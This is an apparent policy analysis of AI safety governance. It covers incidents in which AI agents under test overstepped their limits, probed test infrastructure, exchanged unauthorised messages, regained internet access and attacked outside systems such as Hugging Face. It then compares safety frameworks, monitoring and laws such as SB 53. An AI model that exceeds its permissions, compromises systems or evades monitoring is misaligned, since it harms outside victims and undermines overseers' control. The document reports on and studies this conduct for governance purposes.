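| Hugging Face, July | A research model not meant for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The test infrastructure, the monitoring, and how staff passed on warnings |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | An internal model, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, with an evaluation partner | The network set-up, and what each side had agreed to do |
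| Medicare portal, June | An unidentified OpenAI model | Not public | OpenAI's controls on its agents, and its procedure for telling victims |
| UK AISI's tests, July | Mainly Mythos 5, with its cyber filters off | UK AISI | AISI's network controls, monitoring and task instructions |

Testing the model on its own might have given a warning in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more frequent as training went on. A model-level review before the cyber tests could have looked for both. AISI has since shown that evaluators can test for such behaviour without real victims. In September it published simulation results in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

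But the reviewer would have had to test the model as the researchers were using it. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it added the software and standing instructions used with the model in ChatGPT. A reviewer who tested only that public configuration could have correctly passed the model as a product and still missed the danger in the laboratory, where those protections were absent.

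A developer-level review had a better chance of finding the problem. OpenAI was already monitoring its models' written reasoning in many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations, and a reviewer who asked for a list of unmonitored activities should have found that gap. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident. Even so, it suggests that the missing coverage mattered more than the limits of the monitoring technique.

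A broad review that relied on documents might still have failed, because in June it would have found a test environment that OpenAI had checked and approved. To learn about the message board, a reviewer would have needed to talk to the team that noticed it in late May, or read that team's logs, within the following six weeks. An annual audit could easily have missed that period, which is one argument for Dario Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators permanent access. No reviewer could have listed the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited; a reviewer could only have asked how much damage would follow if such a flaw existed.

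Reading the contract might not have been enough in Anthropic's case either. If each organisation believed the other had disconnected the machines, both sets of paperwork could have looked correct, so someone had to check the connection itself. Contracts could at least specify who checks it and who tells the victims. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a government workshop in May wanted stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities.

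The AISI incident complicates any proposal to hand the work to a more independent tester. AISI had its own security team, experience with frontier models and no product to sell, yet it gave agents more access than it could safely supervise. In some runs, its instructions also wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but this does not fully explain the incident, because agents also misbehaved when the instructions were correct.

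These tests were part of the effort to decide whether models were safe. Evaluators would learn less about what a thief or a skilled attacker could do with a model if they stopped removing its filters, but removing them makes the test hazardous, so somebody has to review it before it starts. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, has called for verification to cover the people, organisations and processes around a model, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. For evaluations like these, that would mean checking who can stop a run at night as well as the model itself.

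### Ten practices from US agencies

On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA published ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The document uses the administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI. CISA aimed the practices particularly at "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. That description closely fits the Hugging Face tests.

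The most important advice for the scope of reviews is to carry out a structured risk assessment before a training run, an evaluation or a deployment, and to start only if the organisation's senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. One assessment can cover several runs, according to a summary by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green in the National Law Review. The government's review before release, which the NSA and CISA also help to run, has no equivalent step. The practices also recommend independent auditors, but the company still decides whether to proceed.

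The advice on restarting after an incident is that, before agents resume work, the organisation should confirm that its monitors and shutdown mechanisms function and that its new controls would have caught the original incident. It can do this by replaying what the agent did. In early July, OpenAI repaired the faults it knew about and restarted, and agents soon regained internet access by a similar route. A replay might have exposed the weakness, but it tests only the incident that investigators have understood, and the people in charge had not yet understood this one.

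The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The definition therefore covers an agent under test that deletes a stranger's files while pursuing its assigned task, but not one that deletes them because it obeyed a command a criminal had hidden on a web page. This distinction helps a developer that wants to know whether its model departs from instructions by itself. It is less useful to the stranger, who loses the files in both cases, and investigators may not know the cause when they must decide whether to report the deletion.

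A TechRadar writer makes a related complaint, that none of the known victims was training or evaluating an agent when an incident reached it, so none belonged to the document's main audience. He says four developers disclosed about 30 incidents between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His own tally is over 80, but that figure depends on how he counts, and he works for a company that sells security services. The complaint is partly unfair, because under the practices, operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including organisations that were not the final target. The document also recommends sharing lessons with evaluation contractors and infrastructure providers.

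The document is voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, although it includes a reminder to meet reporting duties under other laws. The Epstein Becker Green lawyers expect its practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer acted reasonably. That could happen in a lawsuit over a future breach, if the court accepted the comparison. A contract could make the practices binding sooner, for instance if a developer required its evaluation partner to follow them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has begun, under rules it wrote itself, to require a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next.

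### British plans and voluntary access

UK AISI reached a similar conclusion about timing in its incident report. It warned that harm may arise when capable agents "operating in an internal research or privileged-access setting" exceed their authority, as well as when people misuse public models. AISI then published a post on 12 October about the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need and how it would develop them with industry. The post creates no duties, and AISI has no power to approve or ban a model.

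On the same day, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026). That advice would not have protected Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model that caused most of the damage.

Narayan also announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control over AI, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The amendments would bind the organisations they cover if Parliament passed them, but the government had not settled many of the details.

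AISI still needs developers' consent to test their models, and in September it did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Fladgate describes this as Anthropic's decision, while The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By 12 October AISI was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Narayan said he was confident that access would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on other people's technology could not take it for granted.

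### Australia's proposed duties

Australia has gone furthest towards a binding rule that covers all of development. On 10 November its government announced that it would legislate safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. Companies would have to maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment, manage serious risks, and allow independent evaluation of their models. They would also have to report incidents rapidly, publish a safety and security framework, and follow updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with "significant penalties" for breaches, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

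On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare incident, all of which it has accepted. One is to consider compulsory reporting, with fixed deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. Any deadline of a few weeks or less would have made OpenAI's delay unlawful.

The review also suggested exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. These suggestions could conflict. A company that finds an agent probing someone else's server is more likely to report it if the report can't be used against the company. But without an exception for recklessness, the same protection could shield a developer that had ignored repeated warnings.

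The definition of an incident will matter just as much. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents exceeded acceptable bounds, according to an Axios report that Fladgate cites. A regulator that received a report of every case might overlook the few that reached outsiders. If it asked only for confirmed breaches, it would not learn of activity like the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May.

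The Australian plan doesn't bind anyone yet. The government has published no draft law, start date or threshold for deciding which companies count as frontier developers. Elsewhere, some duties already apply before release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to plan for the risks of using models internally. The paper also notes that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

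An Australian law would have power over foreign developers because they want to sell in Australia, which makes research models harder to cover. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not for sale anywhere. The promised controls at "all stages" could cover such a model if they apply to everything a company trains, but not if they apply only to models it offers to Australians. The drafters will also have to decide whether a developer is responsible for a contractor that tests its models abroad.

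## Safety frameworks that companies write for themselves

Few laws yet cover models that a company keeps for its own use, so developers have written most of the rules for such models themselves. In a safety framework, a developer states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model becomes capable enough to pose them. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September.

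Twelve companies had a safety framework by December 2025, when METR compared the frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Twenty had promised to publish one, at the Seoul summit in 2024 or later. METR looked for nine elements in each framework. All 12 companies describe safeguards for deployed models, and 11 describe how they protect their model weights from theft. Elements that could delay a product are less common. Nine companies say when they would halt deployment, and eight say when they would halt development. Only seven say they will try to draw out a model's full ability during tests, although a test that underestimates a model's ability will not trigger any of the other steps.

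These counts don't measure how strictly a company applies what it has written. METR lists xAI among the companies with capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, found no procedure at xAI that connects a breached threshold to a release decision. METR also counted the halting conditions in Anthropic's 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced two months later.

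### Three frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had reached version 3.0 when METR made its comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a review | The calendar, every three to six months; also a significantly more capable release or a significantly riskier internal model | Signs that a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" capability threshold | Signs that a model has reached a "Critical Capability Level" |
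| Risks examined | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, machine-learning research, misalignment |
| Internal use and training | Covers the riskiest internal models, but sets no separate review before a training run | Requires security controls while a High model is in development, and full safeguards at that stage for a Critical one | Covers internal deployment since a recent update |
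| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, who can overrule an internal Safety Advisory Group | Unclear, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Who may see the evidence | At least 200 employees see everything; the public sees a redacted report; outside reviewers see more in some cases | Internal decision-makers see reports on capabilities and safeguards, which OpenAI said it would publish | The Future of Life Institute has called for an independent audit |

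Anthropic's thresholds leave out cyberattacks, the only subject of the US government's review. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills and restricts their use, but version 3.4 of its framework sets no capability level at which it must do so. The 2025 version at least covered cyber operations, according to METR's comparison.

All three frameworks now cover internal models. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly more risk than any it has already analysed publicly. Anthropic makes that determination itself, and staff may already be using the model by then. Its next periodic report must also review the decision to let them use it. OpenAI's rule for Critical models applies earlier, requiring safeguards during development whether or not the company plans a release.

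Executives make the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, report their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. This exception is sensible because a company under competitive pressure will find that argument attractive. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives.

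Anthropic and OpenAI also keep separate documents for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, while its newer Frontier Governance Framework explains how it meets those requirements. In a list of complaints reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, some of Anthropic's promises about internal use may appear only in the main policy, which a regulator has less power to enforce.

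### From a threshold to a release

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a framework is supposed to work. Before testing any particular model, OpenAI decides which risks to track. According to The Decoder's summary of the 2025 revision, it tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The Safety Advisory Group then approves an account of how the harm could happen, and OpenAI sets thresholds based on that account. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a Critical one creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

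On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert opinion. When tests are imperfect, the cautious way to apply a threshold is to act before there is proof that a model has crossed it, as OpenAI did here.

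OpenAI then assesses its safeguards. One report describes what the model can do and another describes how well the safeguards work, and the people who approve a release use both. For a Critical model, the safeguards have to cover OpenAI's own development work as well as its customers.

Judging the remaining risk is the least exact step. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but doesn't quantify the phrase. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, about 100 of every 10,000 attempts succeed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage each one does and how quickly the company can close the accounts. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what the phrase means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the sections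 on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the text commits the company to little.

Finally, the company's leaders decide. The highest threshold in OpenAI's framework changed the conditions for developing and selling Astra, and OpenAI itself judged whether it had met them.

### From one model to the whole company

A developer that reviews models one at a time, however carefully, can compare each new model with the last one, find little difference, and never ask how much risk has accumulated. Such reviews can also miss risks that depend less on the model than on how the company uses it.

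Anthropic has tried to deal with this by publishing periodic Risk Reports, which assess the company's models and practices together as of a particular date. A report must describe each threat, the evidence about the models, and the protections in place. It must then judge the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (2026) appeared in February.

The second, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), addresses misalignment by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that expected harm from their known faults is low, and that serious unknown faults are unlikely. It adds that the company would probably catch or contain much of the harm if those judgements were wrong. That last claim depends on how Anthropic monitors its staff's use of the models, reviews the code they write, and isolates its training and test environments,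 so testing the model alone could not establish it. The report also treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from use inside Anthropic than from customers' use, which is a strong reason to include internal deployment in a review.

The August report covers an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how far it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). A review tied to public releases would not have covered Model 2, the more capable of the two.

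Company-wide reports go out of date. The August report describes Anthropic as of 15 July, and the policy allows up to six months before the next one. Anthropic says the gap between the coverage date and publication lets it be more thorough. Anthropic must analyse a significantly more capable model when it releases one, so its customers do not have to rely entirely on the periodic reports.

METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both reports, with access to material that Anthropic did not publish. In the February report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR later issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly (METR, 2026).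 The outside review seems to have had some effect, even though METR had no power to block anything.

The reviewers were more satisfied with the August report. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

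Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which important evidence it had to leave out. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is plausible here, because the evidence that AI is speeding up research consists largely of research methods, but the public still has to rely on METR's word.

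Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated research, and also leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

The threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to tie a company-wide risk to a particular model. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it sees or expects AI capabilities improving at double their earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research.

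Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold improvement. A company at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling the productivity of researchers is a lower bar, because twice as much research effort does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

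On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (filing quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, the system card for its new Mythos 5.2 model had said that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card describes a model and the filing describes where the company expects its research to go.

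The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do next. Its policy requires outside review of reports on models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says none has. Read literally, the policy would let the company declare that it has met its most serious threshold without having to get an outside review. Anthropic may well read the policy more broadly, and it had already invited METR to do a review.

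Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold twice in 2026 before announcing in November that the threshold had been met. The July revision excluded cases in which AI greatly sped up research but overall progress stayed constant or slowed for other reasons. A critic could say that Anthropic changed the threshold because it was close to meeting it, but the November announcement is some evidence against that, since Anthropic declared the threshold met under the new definition.

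### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different way to look beyond the finished model, suggesting that developers should make a safety case before a frontier training run continues.

Because the final model would not exist yet to be tested, such a case would have to show that the developer could contain and monitor the system during training, and explain any worrying behaviour so far. For example, during the training that preceded the Hugging Face attack, a reviewer who had to approve the next stage could have asked why the model was probing its surroundings more often.

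The proposal's value depends on who judges the case. If the executives who want the model also approve the argument for training it, the company gains a written record and a chance to stop, but little independent scrutiny. An outside judge would need access to the training run, which is among a developer's most valuable secrets, and would have to work quickly because idle computers are expensive.

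### The pause pledge that Anthropic dropped

A company can change its own framework whenever it likes. Anthropic's public log of such changes (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in 2024 the company extended its evaluation interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed work. The company also voluntarily disclosed that it had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.

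Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the policy's threshold for automated research, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the unconditional commitment in version 3.0 of the policy.

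Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every developer. If one careful company stopped and the others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. So its policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

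The new text still requires Anthropic to delay in two cases. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong protections, Anthropic must delay until it matches them. But neither condition applies if one rival is close behind with weak protections. Commercial pressure would be greatest in that situation, which is a realistic possibility because companies release competing models within weeks of one another.

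Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals for its own safety work, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this in October, almost three months early. The goal is specific enough to be useful, but Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

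The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the retreat a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". They want Anthropic to restore the pledge. They also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their own promises to pause unilaterally. Calvin lists the new policy among his reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety.

The best defence of Anthropic's new policy comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation. GovAI thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company would not follow in practice. It adds that the policy's overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

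GovAI's point about honesty is persuasive, but it also supports much of the critics' case. If the old pledge would have failed once it became burdensome, outsiders should never have relied on it as a limit. Removing the pledge took away a false assurance, but it also took away the main thing enforcing it, which was the embarrassment Anthropic would have faced for breaking it.

Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule that clearly required it to. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not satisfactory by then. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The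 Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

These steps make the February change look less like a decision to race regardless of the consequences. But Anthropic chose how long they last and can shorten them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, so Amodei appears to accept that voluntary action is not enough.

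### The model that OpenAI did not release

OpenAI's most striking decision to hold back a model also did not clearly follow from its framework. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do.

The thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure a model's ability to cause severe harm in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A tendency to exceed permission is a different fault. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor can still be less safe to release if it is more likely to hack without being asked. The framework discusses misalignment, but its capability thresholds don't specify how often a model may exceed its instructions before OpenAI must withhold it. The decision therefore seems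 to have depended more on judgement than on a written limit.

OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. After the Hugging Face breach, another incident caused by a model with a known fault would have been very hard to defend. OpenAI also had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it was not giving up its whole business. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released Astra 6.2 in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). These reasons don't make the decision insincere, but they make it weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if holding back a model meant falling far behind a competitor.

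The framework probably still helped, because a company that has tests, staff to run them and a habit of deciding before release is more likely to notice a fault like this one. Both companies' actions suggest that frameworks are better at producing information than at controlling what executives do with it. That is also why the Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. The leaders who shelved one model could use that power to release the next against the group's advice.

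### Grades for external testing and internal deployment

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators. Staff gathered public documents and sent each company a questionnaire. Seven experts in AI research and governance then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their marks.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
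|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant to pre-deployment reviews because it covers the tests that companies ran on their main models, including tests by outsiders. OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers. The reviewers also found that the leading companies' frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits and did not make clear who had the authority to decide.

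The institute told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before staff use a model widely. OpenAI now has an alignment check that can block such use. Google DeepMind received credit for adding internal deployment to its framework. The evidence on internal deployment is thin, since only three of the questionnaire's 34 questions dealt with it, compared with 16 on whistleblowing policies.

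The grades are less precise than they look. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators, and the institute keeps the individual marks confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C+ reflects agreement or an average of very different opinions. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire, so some of their low marks may reflect the lack of a response as well as poor practice. The overall grade also combines pre-release testing with matters such as privacy and military contracts. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so OpenAI's C+ for risk assessment does not reflect the Hugging Face breach.

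## California's SB 53 and the state laws that regulate the developer

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has allowed the state to fine large AI developers that break their own safety frameworks. Most of the law's duties apply to the company as a whole, and few to particular models. Less than three months before the governor signed it, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws should work roughly this way.

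### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject two better-known targets for regulation, the use of AI and the model itself. A law aimed at uses puts duties on whoever applies AI to a task such as hiring or lending. But a customer can do little about a model that learned during training to deceive people, and may be deceived by it too. Such laws can also cover a lot of harmless activity. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to work or services. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer might have needed both just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advert.

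A law that regulates models has to define which ones it covers, usually by a computing threshold such as 10²⁶ training operations. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers. It almost certainly fell below that threshold, but it could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Such models do even better when they compute for longer before answering, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

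Which operations count toward the total is open to argument. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's main training, 2 × 10²⁵ for further training, and 2 × 10²⁵ to run an older model that generates training data for the new one. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ if generating the data counts and 9 × 10²⁵ if it doesn't, so the answer determines whether the law applies.

Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together. For example, a skilled agent with little knowledge of biology might be able to query a weaker model trained on unpublished facts about pathogens. Each model could pass its own review, and only someone reviewing the whole company would check whether the agent has that access.

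Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug makers with banks. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory rarely makes the drug more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can suddenly make a sound financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. A frontier model is closer to the financial product, since its safety depends on the developer's monitoring and security for as long as people use it.

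A company-level duty could cover how a developer trains, tests, stores and deploys all its models, as well as its staff vetting and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer might report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its systems, and sooner if it was about to take a step that could add serious risk. Nobody would then need to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. The paper leaves open how strict the duties should be, with options ranging from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo.

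Their sample trigger would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Spending patterns change more slowly than models do, and legislators without technical training can understand them.

### Small firms, large firms and the choice of trigger

Most laws still use compute thresholds because a developer can tell before training whether the law will apply, and an outsider can often make a rough estimate. A capability trigger, such as the classified cyber benchmark under the federal executive order, is tied more directly to the harm because it covers any model that can do specified dangerous things.

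Four invented developers show where the triggers differ. The last column applies SB 53, which combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

| Invented developer | $1 billion spending | 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous capability | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-person firm whose 4 × 10²⁵ model is unusually good at designing viruses | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if someone tests it | No duties |
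| A laboratory that sells nothing, spends $2 billion a year and has trained a 3 × 10²⁶ model | Covered | Covered | Depends on the model | Lighter duties |
| A conglomerate that spends $1.5 billion on a mediocre 2 × 10²⁶ chatbot | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Full duties |
| A conglomerate that spends $50 million on a small model for questions about its appliances | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | No duties |

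Small firms are the hardest case for company-based regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to many developers behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer to this. California's legislators similarly acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

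A capability trigger would cover the firm, but only after someone had tested its model. If a bad result brings legal duties, the firm has a reason not to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise this problem for large developers too, since the public relies on those developers for most of what it knows about dangerous models. They also point out that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when such abilities are hardest to measure.

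Covering the conglomerate with the mediocre chatbot is a smaller mistake. If the law requires only disclosure, the company has to write some reports of little interest. A licence or a resident inspector would be a much heavier burden. A spending or compute trigger is therefore a reasonable way to choose who must disclose, but a poor way to choose which models need intensive testing.

A company might try to avoid a spending trigger by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked firms as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be obvious. SB 53 similarly adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's own.

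### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning and other modifications by the developer count towards the total. A frontier developer is a company that has trained such a model or started to. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that makes small changes to someone else's open-weight model appears to fall outside both definitions, because the developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing.

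| Duty | Which developers | What the duty attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large | The company, across all its frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report | All, with risk assessments from large ones | Each new or substantially modified model |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large | The company's own use of its models |
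| Report critical safety incidents | All | An event involving one or more models |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | All | The company |
| Protect whistleblowers | All, with an anonymous channel at large ones | The company |

The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how the developer makes sure that staff follow the framework. The developer must also describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

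The transparency report is the requirement closest to a pre-deployment review of a single model. The developer must publish it before or when it deploys the model. A small frontier developer can limit the report to basic facts such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and any restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. No official has to read the report or approve the model, and the law doesn't prescribe any particular test.

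The law also leaves each large developer to decide, and explain in its framework, when a model has been "substantially modified" enough to require a new report. Ball and Ramakrishnan had warned that this threshold would be hard to define.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are due every three months unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential. This duty doesn't depend on a release, so it can cover models that the federal review would miss, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, if that model's training passed 10²⁶ operations. It is less clear that the duty would have covered the tests in which the attack began, because the law doesn't define "internal use" and a developer could argue that evaluating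 a model is part of developing it. The framework more clearly covers such tests, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions development and storage as well as use.

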